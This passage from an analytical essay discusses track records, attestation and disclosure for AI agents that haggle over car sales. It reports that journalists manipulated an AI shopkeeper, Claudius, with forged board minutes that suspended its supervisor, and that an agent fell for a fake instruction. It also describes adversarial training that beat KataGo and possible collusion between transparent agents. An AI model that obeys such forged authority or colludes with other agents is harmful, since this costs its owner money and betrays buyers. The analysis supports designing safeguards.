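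A new owner is another reason to restart an agent's record, because owners differ in what they will let an agent do. In the study by Mell and colleagues, participants imagined negotiating something important, such as a car purchase. Those who expected to program an agent accepted deceptive tactics somewhat more (4.17 out of 7) than those who expected to negotiate themselves (3.86). Inexperienced negotiators accounted for most of the gap. But earlier research by de Melo and colleagues found that people programmed agents to be fairer than they were in person, so an auditor can't assume that delegation always affects owners' behavior in the same way.

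The same owner may also change her mind about how her agent should bargain. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World*, asked people how they would program an agent, had them bargain for ten minutes against somebody else's agent, and asked again. People's willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after they faced a tough agent, even though the tough agents never lied. It barely changed after they faced a fair one. These are questionnaire answers, and Project Deal found that instructions to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference to results. But a dealership that has had a month of difficult customers may well loosen its agent's instructions, and the agent's record should show when the instructions changed.

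### Keeping the record attached to the agent

A dealership could escape a bad record by renaming its agent and starting again, which is called whitewashing. This harms honest newcomers as well as buyers. Suppose half of the agents without a record are new and honest, and half are the worst agents under new names. The honest agents' cars are worth $12,000 to a buyer and the others' are worth $11,000, so a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay $11,500 to either. Honest newcomers then get $500 less than each car is worth, and whitewashers get $500 more.

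Friedman and Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change names for free, a community has to treat every newcomer with some suspicion, because any of them might be a cheat who has just changed names. Newcomers are therefore at a disadvantage until they have earned trust. Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies: entry fees and identifiers that a person can obtain only once.

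An entry fee can stop agents from escaping a bad record under a new name only if the fee is more than the new name is worth. If a dishonest agent can sell 40 cars before its new record turns bad, and gains $500 on each, the new name is worth $20,000. A marketplace could demand a deposit larger than that and return it once the agent has a good record, but small honest dealerships might struggle to raise the money.

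US states license car dealers, which gives each dealership something close to an identifier it can't easily replace. A marketplace could file every agent's record under the dealer's license number, with a separate entry for each version. If a dealership renamed its agent, buyers could still find the old entries. Large groups with several licenses might still move a bad agent between lots, so the marketplace should link licenses with the same owner.

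Permanent names also stop dealerships from restarting an agent under new names until it gets a clean record by chance. An agent that has a 3 percent chance of making a false statement in any given conversation has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 conversations without one. If its owner can start again and publish only the best of five attempts, the chance of a clean record is 22 percent.

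Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would let a buyer confirm that she is dealing with the agent the record describes. But an identifier alone doesn't show that the agent still has the same model and instructions.

Existing technical standards provide less than this. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange work. Each agent publishes an agent card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include a name, a description, a version and skills. No required or optional field covers past conduct. The dealership would also fill in the version number itself.

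The owner can sign the card cryptographically, so that software can detect any later change. This guards against shadowing, an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, sending customers to an impostor. But a dishonest dealership can sign a card too, and as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't show whether the organization behind the key deserves trust. A2A also has no standard registry for looking up agents.

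*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes registries for agents' identities, reputations and independent checks. They would run on blockchains, public ledgers from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. The identity and reputation registries went live in January 2026, and by mid-May they held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains.

Few of those ratings are useful to a stranger. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found that between 98.7 and 100 percent of them, depending on the blockchain, included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can do so from a new account. Posting a rating typically costs between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. Among agents scored on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one top rating to raise its average to 90.

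The averages are easy to distort because the software accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Some users entered revenue in dollars, which a simple average would mix with scores out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people. They flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. The flagged accounts made up 59 to 91 percent of reviewers. Removing their ratings would leave 16 percent of rated agents on one blockchain with no ratings, and 78 and 87 percent on the other two.

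Identities in these registries are also transferable. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, another draft of the standard, lets an agent's owner transfer its identity to somebody else. A dealership could therefore buy an identity with a spotless history and run a different agent under it.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified transaction, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and limiting each reviewer's influence. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the total trust that honest agents extend to a cluster of accounts, so that adding fake ones gains nothing. But even verified car buyers can't report a lie they never noticed. The registry for independent checks would suit an auditor's findings better, though Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it.

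### Proving what the agent knew and what rule it followed

An attestation can fill some of the gaps if it covers the claim in dispute. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) uses a mathematical model to separate two kinds of attestation. Signal attestation proves what information the seller's agent had about the product's value. Execution attestation proves that the price came from the rule the seller promised to follow.

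Suppose the dealership promises that its agent will leave the buyer at least 10 percent of what the car is worth to her. The agent estimates that worth at $12,000 and asks for $10,800. The buyer's own agent is instructed to insist on the same 10 percent, but it estimates the car's worth to her at $11,000 and won't go above $9,900. The deal fails even though both agents apply the same rule.

Signal attestation might save the sale. If the dealership proves that its agent had a favorable inspection report, the buyer's agent may raise its estimate of the car's value. Execution attestation would address a different worry, that the dealership's agent ignored the promised rule and charged more because the buyer's messages sounded desperate. Neither would prove that the car is worth $12,000.

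Proof of restraint can also benefit the seller. In one of Xie's numerical examples, execution attestation leads the seller to limit its prices and the buyer to relax her demands, and the seller's payoff rises by 29 percent before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the figures to show that this can happen, so they don't predict what a dealership would gain. Signal attestation benefits buyers less reliably, because it can help a seller justify a higher price without making the trade more valuable. The restraint may also depend on a lasting identity. In Xie's model, a seller that holds back only to protect future business stops once it can reset its name.

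The distinction matters for an honesty record too. Suppose the agent tells a buyer that the hatchback has never been in an accident, when it has. Signal attestation could show whether the agent had the accident report. The agent is at fault if it did; otherwise, the dealership failed to supply it. The auditor should count both cases because the buyer was misled in each, but the dealership needs to know whether to fix the agent or the way it supplies reports.

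Execution attestation is weaker for a language model than for a pricing formula. A formula produces the price it is supposed to, but a model instructed to "never invent another buyer" may still invent one. Attestation can prove that the agent had the instruction but not that it obeyed, so someone still has to read the conversations.

Attestation can show that the auditor is reading the right agent's conversations. *KNOX* (2026) describes secure hardware that signs a statement tying each run of a model to its prompt and policy, so that nobody can substitute a looser policy later. If every conversation carried such a signature, a dealership couldn't pass off a more honest agent's conversations as those of the agent being audited. It could still leave some out, so the system should number them consecutively and the auditor should ask about any gaps.

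Buyers may not respond sensibly to these proofs. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether AI agents shared more information when they received valid proof that their environment was secure than when they were only told it was. With proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared 170 percent more, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o shared less. A person without an agent can't check a cryptographic signature and will have to rely on whoever checked it for her.

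| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The agent has the same name as before | Whether its model or instructions have changed |
| Signed A2A card | Nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it | Whether its claims are true |
| ERC-8004 rating | An account posted this score | Whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent |
| Signal attestation | What information the agent had | Whether it used the information honestly |
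| Execution attestation | Which rule or instructions the agent ran under | For a language model, whether it obeyed them |
| Audit of random conversations | Roughly how often this version made false statements | What the next version will do |

### A notice for the car buyer

The buyer needs very little of this on her screen. A marketplace could put five lines beside the price of the hatchback:

> 1. You will be writing to an AI that sells cars for this dealership.
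> 2. It said something false about a car, a fee or another buyer in 6 of 400 conversations. In 4 of those 6, the false statement was about a fee.
> 3. The dealership kept 57 of the 60 promises the AI made in the 400 conversations.
> 4. An auditor paid by this marketplace chose the 400 at random from all 900 held between January and September 2026.
> 5. These figures are for version 3.2, the one now in use.

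The second line suggests that she ask for the total price in writing. A link could lead to the margin of error, the definitions and the results for earlier versions. The notice leaves out both bargaining measures and star ratings, which tend to inflate.

Dealerships that write their own notices will be tempted by vaguer claims. These four should make a buyer or regulator suspicious:

- "Read 50 real conversations with our assistant." Someone chose the 50, so they prove almost nothing.
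- "Passed 1,000 honesty tests." The agent may behave differently with customers, and a developer's model card has the same weakness.
- "Only three complaints this year." Three complaints from 60 customers would be worrying, and three from 6,000 would not.
- "No false statements since 2024." The dealership has probably changed the model or its instructions several times since then, and the agent she is about to deal with may have started work last week.

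## Weighing the cost to the agent's own user

The dealership pays for the agent and might object to the five-line notice, because whatever a customer learns about the agent may cost the dealership money. An opponent who can study an agent can look for its habits, prepare for them and beat it, and the agent's principal bears the loss. A salesman who falls for a trick once will probably watch for it afterward, but an agent may fall for it with every customer until somebody notices and changes the software.

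How much the dealership could lose depends on what the opponent can study. Some of the best evidence comes from board games, because people have played strong programs with very different amounts of access to them.

### What two chess champions could study

In February 1996, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue. Schaeffer and Plaat recount that he studied the program's play and found weaknesses, winning three of the other five games and drawing two. IBM then prepared a new version largely in secret, which beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

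*Brains in Bahrain* (Keene, 2001) reports that IBM had thousands of Kasparov's games to prepare from but did not show him any by the new version of Deep Blue. IBM also changed the program after every game, which the rules allowed. During the match, Kasparov asked for printouts of the computer's analysis, and later that month he complained in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that he still did not have the complete set. He challenged IBM to a rematch and asked to see in advance the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played with his representative present. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reports that IBM turned him down and retired the machine. IBM later put the match logs online, when they could no longer help him.

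Vladimir Kramnik, the next champion, got far more than Kasparov had asked for when he played the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002) lists the terms, and The Kurzweil Library's *Man leads machine in chess duel* (2002) reports that he received his copy of the program three months before the match.

| | Kasparov, 1997 | Kramnik, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
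| Access before the match | No games by the current version | A copy to practice against, and the hardware it would run on |
| Changes to the program | After every game | Code frozen months ahead |
| Long games | No adjournments | Could adjourn after move 56 and analyze the position with Fritz |
| Result | Lost 3.5–2.5 | Drew 4–4 |

Two matches between different players and programs can't show how much the access was worth. Schaeffer and Plaat blame Kasparov's defeat partly on a much-improved Deep Blue and partly on his preparation, since he refused to believe that the machine could play much better than commercial programs. He also chose openings he seldom played.

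The first half of Kramnik's match is more informative. Months of practice gave Kramnik, one of the world's best players, a 3–1 lead after four games. Kohlmeyer (2022), in *20 years ago*, quotes one of Fritz's developers complaining that they had "invariably got positions on the board that Kramnik wanted". A dealership would fear the same from a well-prepared customer. But Kramnik then tired in the heat, blundered a piece in the fifth game, attacked too riskily in the sixth and lost both, which erased his lead. Kohlmeyer, who reported from Bahrain, also says that Fritz's team had programmed it better by then and that it stopped exchanging queens early. This is hard to reconcile with the freeze, unless the team adjusted only Fritz's choice of openings.

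### A Go program that amateurs could have beaten

The board game Go provides stronger evidence for the dealership. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. They could run any position through its neural network but could not see the network's internal settings. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.

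The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72 percent when it examined ten million. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

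People could use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by reading the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people used the same approach against several other leading programs.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding them took an automated search against a frozen copy, and a few game records were then enough to teach others to exploit them. If a dealership's agent had such a weakness, the dealership might lose little to the first customer who found it and a great deal to everyone who read about it online.

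KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries trained further against the improved program won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others. In each case, they trained an attacker against the defended program. These are the results when the program examined 65,536 positions per move:

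| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Training easily stopped almost any particular attack and made new ones harder to find. More thinking time also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the research, one attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 version fell from 65 percent to 27 percent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096. Still, a program that loses 42 percent of its games to such a weak player is not secure.

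Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if its developers kept updating it while attackers were still learning. IBM did something like this in 1997. But frequent updates conflict with keeping a good record, because an audit of 400 conversations applies only to the version that held them. The dealership can partly avoid this problem by updating how its agent haggles without changing the instructions and software that govern what it says about cars, fees and other buyers. The auditor would have to check that the honesty results still held after each update, since changing one part of a language model's instructions can affect how it follows the rest.

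### Customers who talked a shop out of its stock

Unlike a Go program, an AI shopkeeper can lose its owner's money. In late 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with it through a chat channel, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They twice got it to cut every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged board minutes suspending its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

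This is evidence that people can exploit an AI seller without any skill at bargaining. The agents in MIT's competition also fell for a fake instruction, but the attacker there was another AI. Claudius is a weak argument for secrecy, though, because the journalists had no published record to work from. They had plenty of time and could keep trying things on the live agent until something worked. Any dealership that lets the public chat with its agent gives customers a similar opportunity. Companies such as CarEdge, whose software already contacts dealers by the hundred, are best placed to use it. If the dealership hides its agent's record, professional opponents can still compile their own, but the woman buying one hatchback won't have one.

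An ordinary program, separate from the agent, could have prevented most of the loss by refusing any sale below cost, regardless of the forged minutes. The dealership can block sales below $9,000 in the same way. A clever customer could still talk the agent down to $9,000, which would cost the dealership its share of the surplus, but she could not get the car for less.

### Businesses that recognize a buyer's agent

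If the buyer has an agent of her own, disclosure could hurt her too. People made lower offers to players they believed were AI, and a business can refuse to deal with an agent at all. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, accusing it of disguising the agent as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same access as the customer. That dispute concerned access to a shop with fixed prices, so it does not show how businesses treat agents that haggle.

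There is little evidence yet about car dealers. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asked CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, whether businesses should be free to turn agents away or offer them different prices. Shefska accepted that a dealership may check that an agent is authorized and its requests are genuine. But he thought that if a dealership would give a human shopper a written price, it should need a compelling operational or security reason to withhold that price from her agent. He also predicted that dealers who welcome agents will win customers from those who don't. He may be right, but he sells such an agent and documented no case of a dealer refusing one.

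Businesses are likely to find it easier to recognize AI agents. Meta and the software company Sierra plan a protocol that would let businesses identify authorized agents, according to Kern's article. A dealership that knows only that it is dealing with an AI has to treat all shopping agents alike, but one that also has their bargaining records can single out the toughest negotiators.

Suppose one shopping agent usually gets 4 percent off the first asking price and another gets 12 percent. A dealership that knows their records and wants $10,500 for a hatchback can ask the first agent for about $10,940 and the second for about $11,930. If both agents get their usual discounts, both pay $10,500, and the user who chose the better haggler gains nothing from it. The dealership might also decide that the second agent is not worth answering.

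### Three levels of access

An opponent might receive summary statistics, full transcripts or a copy of the agent to practice against, but the objection is framed as if disclosure were a single thing.

| What the opponent gets | What she can do with it | What it may cost the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics, such as 6 conversations in 400 with a false statement | Decide which claims to check and whether to deal at all | Little, unless the statistics cover prices or concessions |
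| Transcripts of all 400 conversations | Learn when the agent lowers its price, which arguments move it and roughly where it stops | Much of its share of the surplus, and its other customers' privacy |
| A copy to practice against | Try thousands of approaches and keep the best one | The same share of the surplus, including through weaknesses nobody has found yet |

Kramnik and the Go researchers had a copy of the program they played against. Kasparov wanted something closer to transcripts, and in 1996 he had needed only a handful of games to find weaknesses. None of them won with the help of summary statistics, so the contests are evidence against giving opponents transcripts or copies of an agent, but little evidence about the effect of disclosing a count of its false statements.

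A copy is especially dangerous because buyers can practice on it so easily. Suppose a buyer's software tries 50 different scripts on a copy of the dealership's agent, 200 times each, and finds one that lowers the average price of the hatchback from $10,500 to $9,400, saving her $1,100. If she posts the script online and 30 customers a month use it, the dealership loses $33,000 a month until it finds out why.

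An auditor may still need a copy to send test enquiries to a new version. It can use one under a confidentiality agreement, with a limit on the number of conversations, and the buyer never needs access to the copy.

### What a transcript gives away

Transcripts can reveal the dealership's reservation price even if the agent never states it. Suppose the dealership has sold many hatchbacks of the same model and age, and the transcripts show that the agent rejected final offers of $8,600, $8,800 and $8,950 but accepted $9,050 and $9,300. Each sale puts an upper limit on the reservation price, and each rejected final offer suggests a lower limit, so a reader can guess that the price lies between $8,950 and $9,050. The next buyer can then hold out for $9,050 and keep nearly all of the surplus.

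Her estimate of the seller's lowest price would be less exact with real cars, because they differ in mileage and condition and an agent may let a customer go as a bluff. With several hundred transcripts, however, software could correct for much of this. The transcripts might also include messages between the agent and a sales manager, and if one said "don't go under nine," she wouldn't need to estimate.

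A consumer's agent has the same problem in reverse, since its conversations can reveal her maximum price, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment. A dealership with transcripts of her earlier purchases could estimate her limit before she asked about a car.

Disclosing an agent's track record could also expose other customers' private details. Someone haggling over a car may mention what she still owes on her old one, or that it broke down this morning and she starts a new job on Monday. Even with her name deleted, a neighbor might recognize her from the car, the date and the town. She wrote to the dealership to buy a car and never agreed to let the next buyer read her messages.

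The dealership is therefore right to withhold transcripts from customers. It has much less reason to withhold them from an independent auditor, who can read them in confidence and publish only counts. The auditor's files could still leak, but the dealership can reduce that risk by removing names and loan details before the audit and having the auditor delete the transcripts once the period for disputing the results ends.

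### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of disclosure can reply that summaries reveal little an opponent could exploit. This is mostly true of counts of false statements and broken promises, which don't show when the agent will lower its price.

Even a perfect honesty record can weaken the dealership's bargaining position. Suppose the agent never invents rival buyers and always mentions real ones. When it doesn't mention one, a buyer who knows its record can conclude that nobody else wants the car, and hold out longer. The dealership can prevent this by having the agent decline to discuss other buyers, whether or not there are any. It then loses the benefit of mentioning a real rival, but that seems a modest sacrifice for being believed about everything else.

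The reply does not hold for price statistics, which can reveal a seller's reservation price or a shopping agent's usual discount. Keeping them out of individual records therefore protects the agent's user as well as the counterpart.

Strength protects an agent better against typical opponents than against someone who has found a specific weakness. Chess gives some support to the argument that stronger agents are at less risk. Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006, though he may have played worse that year for other reasons (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Newer models would probably also be harder to fool with forged minutes than Claudius was. But KataGo was far stronger than any human when it lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat. A dealership should not release a copy of its agent just because the agent runs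 on the latest model. A firm price limit in separate software will protect the dealership more reliably.

The most persuasive reply is that a firm selling to consumers has a weaker claim to secrecy than a consumer using an agent. A dealership whose agent is outwitted loses perhaps $1,000 on one sale among hundreds and can read the log and fix the agent, while a buyer in the same position bears the whole loss herself and may never discover it. The dealership also faces mostly amateurs, whereas the buyer's agent faces firms that can pay engineers to study it. Those firms would have a strong incentive to do so, because thousands of people may use the same shopping agent. A trick worth $200 a car would take $20 million from the agent's users over 100,000 purchases.

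This reply justifies asking more of the dealership, but it does not entitle the buyer to the dealership's $9,000 limit or its customers' messages. It also depends on which party is actually stronger. A man who sells two used cars a month using a cheap agent is legally a business, but if he is bargaining with a national rental company, he needs protection about as much as the buyer does. A consumer's agent can't claim secrecy about everything either. The dealership has a fair interest in knowing that the agent really represents a buyer and that she usually collects the cars it agrees to buy. Neither fact would reveal how much she is willing to pay.

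## Designing disclosure that runs both ways

A dealership might show its agent's record more willingly if the buyer had to show something too. Most of the theory behind such exchanges concerns computer programs, which can let the other side read exactly how they will behave. People can't do that, so only part of the theory applies to the hatchback buyer.

### Two programs that read each other

Suppose the buyer has an agent of her own, and that each agent can either bargain candidly or bluff. If both are candid, they quickly agree on $10,500. If both bluff, some deals collapse. These are the average gains:

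| | Buyer's agent is candid | Buyer's agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dealership's agent is candid** | $1,500 each | Dealership $500, buyer $2,000 |
| **Dealership's agent bluffs** | Dealership $2,000, buyer $500 | $1,000 each |

Bluffing earns an agent $500 more whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore bluff, and each side ends up $500 worse off than if both had been candid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agents that meet only once can't solve it by punishing each other later.

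*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a solution for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's text. Both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the car example, cooperating means being candid, so two matching programs are both candid and each side gains $1,500. If the dealership switches to a program that bluffs, the texts no longer match, so the buyer's program bluffs too and the dealership gets $1,000. Neither side can gain by switching, even though they will never meet again.

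Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. A buyer or seller of a hatchback can always walk away with no gain, so a price of $9,100 or $11,900 would be just as stable as $10,500. Having programs read each other can enforce an agreement, but it doesn't determine which agreement is fair.

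Matching texts exactly is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect, and two companies would rarely write identical code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program that responds to what the other program does rather than to its text. It cooperates with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With a probability of 5 percent, the chain ends after 20 steps on average.

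Language models can do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even without the comments and descriptive class names. In another test, language models wrote programs to play against each other. Those instructed to deceive tried feints but did not do much better than their opponents.

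Newer models can presumably read code more accurately. But a dealership's agent is a language model, and nobody can yet tell from its billions of internal settings whether it will invent a rival buyer. The buyer has to rely on the agent's record, which is a much weaker guide than readable code.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines games between programs that have only partial information about each other. It proves that this information makes no difference to the outcome if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, provided that neither player chooses at random. In the car example, both agents would go back to bluffing. A record would also be useless if the dealership could loosen its agent's instructions and keep displaying the old figures. A buyer who gives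 up something in return for a record therefore needs an attestation that the record describes the version of the agent she is dealing with.

Transparency between programs can also help them cooperate against everyone else. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that modeled collusion between AI agents. If two dealerships' agents could read each other's code, each might hold its price at $11,500 for as long as the other did. Any exchange of code should therefore be between a buyer and a seller, not between competing sellers.

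### Revealing a secret on one condition

Bargaining can break down even between honest parties, because the evidence that would settle the matter also exposes a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 and each country would lose 10 by fighting. Country B would win 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. A strong B therefore expects to get 60 from fighting, and a weak B expects 20. Country A believes there is a one in four chance that B is strong. If A offers 60, B will accept either way, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B fights and A expects 20. The low offer gives A an average of 65, so A makes it, and a strong B goes to war. Both would then have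 done better with a split of 65 for B and 35 for A.

B could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also find the weak point in its defenses. A would then offer 60, which is no more than B expects from fighting, and could also attack the weak point, so B keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each side bind itself to a rule that the other can check. Under B's rule, B reveals its secrets only if A has bound itself to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and does whatever hurts A most. They prove that rules like these can support any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under the other's punishment. The result covers cases like this one, where an unconditional right to inspect would fail.

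The hatchback buyer could face a similar problem. Suppose the dealership won't hold the car without proof that she can pay, and her only proof is a lender's letter approving her for $12,000. If she sends it, the dealership's agent can ask for $11,900. If she doesn't, somebody else may buy the car first. With conditional disclosure, her agent would release the letter only if the dealership's agent were already bound to a price of $10,500, regardless of the amount in the letter.

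DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version for computer programs, based on Oesterheld's. It sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit slightly. If it cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the highest possible payoff, or $61 if that payoff is $3,000.

Showing the code creates a further problem, because the code may contain the secret. One proposal is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on anything outside. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's rule withholds, the box deletes its contents.

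DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this, and a human buyer is even further from meeting the requirements. She has no code that the dealership's agent could inspect or run to check whether she will keep her word. Nobody can erase her memory, so if she learns that the dealership would accept $9,000, she will still know it after the exchange fails. She also needs help to check what rule binds the agent. She can still release a document conditionally, but a third party has to hold it and enforce the condition.

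### What a person could offer in return

She does have some useful things to offer, and the cost to her privacy depends heavily on the form they take:

| What she offers | What the dealership learns | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| A refundable $200 deposit | That she is serious | Almost no privacy, but she needs $200 to spare |
| A lender's confirmation that she can pay at least $8,000 | That she isn't just browsing | Little, since the figure is far below her limit |
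| A count of the purchases she has completed and abandoned | Whether she tends to keep agreements | Some of her purchase history |
| Her past negotiations in full | How she bargains and roughly where she stops | Much of her share of the surplus |

The dealership also has a legitimate interest in her honesty. If she trades in her old car, she may know about a gearbox fault that a quick inspection would miss. But even a clean record would be very weak evidence of her honesty, because someone who has bought five cars in twenty years has made so few deals.

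She could lengthen her record by adding negotiations with landlords, employers and people who bought her old furniture. But someone would then have to keep a permanent file on how she behaves in private life, and a landlord might reject her because of an argument over a sofa. That is far too much to ask of her in exchange for a count of the dealership's false statements.

Two sides that disclose the same amount may not learn the same amount. Suppose a car buyer and a dealership's software each try to guess the other's limit, the price at which the other would stop. The software's guess is off by $600 on average, and the buyer's is off by $1,500. They then exchange one page each about their past deals. The software compares her page with thousands of other customers' and cuts its error to $300, while she cuts hers to $1,300. Although each disclosed one page, the gap between their errors grew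 from $900 to $1,000.

It makes more sense to ask whether each side can tell when the other is lying than whether both can predict each other equally well. Equal predictability would be a poor goal for prices, because the dealership would have to reveal either its reservation price or a record of stubbornness that could make its agent's threats more believable. To compare how well each side detects lies, a tester could show dealership staff 50 claims by buyers and show buyers 50 claims by the agent, with half of each set false. If the staff judged 45 correctly and the buyers only 28, the dealership would have more to disclose, even if it had already published a long record.

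### What AI agents do with the information

Giving both sides the same facts doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, mostly by having each bargain with copies of itself. In one setting, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item. In some pairs, each side knew only its own reservation price. In others, each also knew whether any price would suit both sides, or knew both reservation prices exactly. The study is about sharing reservation prices, not track records, but it gives an idea of how agents treat sensitive information.

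The researchers scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. When the agents could exchange up to six messages, seven models scored better knowing both prices than with the yes-or-no hint, and three scored worse. Grok 4.7 was the most extreme of the three. Its agents reached a deal 80 percent of the time with the hint and every time with the exact prices, but the average score of those deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. On the hatchback, a score of 0.17 would mean that one side took about $2,870 of the $3,000 surplus. The side that went first usually did better. Grok's sellers took 98.7 percent of the surplus when they went first and 17.4 percent when the buyer did, even though both sides had the same information.

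Exact information also prevented deals. In a simulated auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. When they knew everyone's exact values rather than only how those values ranked, sellers asked for prices further above their costs with all ten models, and buyers bid further below what the item was worth to them with nine of the ten. With Claude Opus 5.5, the traders' total gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum.

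Exact values were most useful when a good deal was hard to find. They raised total gains for nine of the ten models when agents swapped ten kinds of resource, and they improved every pairing's score when different models haggled over an item with only a small surplus. Settling one price for a hatchback with a $3,000 surplus is easier, so telling both sides that a deal is possible would probably be enough.

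*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) found that an agent may not profit even from information that only it has. In the experiments, agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal.

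When only the seller had the list, its average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's drop is small enough to be chance, but the extra information clearly didn't help it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they usually understood the other side's priorities, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted, such as a particular model or interior, without charging more for it. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

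A buyer shouldn't conclude that revealing her priorities is safe. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and some of the newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did use the information they had to demand more. A dealership could also train its agent to exploit that information.

### How a machine reads a person's record

If buyers supply records, AI agents will read them, and they may not always interpret the same record the same way. *Social Priors* trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI assistants. One copy read that users mostly try to help others, and another read that they mostly exploit others. Each model then received $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Before deciding, the model saw a record of how the other player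 had treated ten earlier partners.

| Record shown | Sent by the model that read about helpful users | Sent by the model that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| A person who had returned plenty | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
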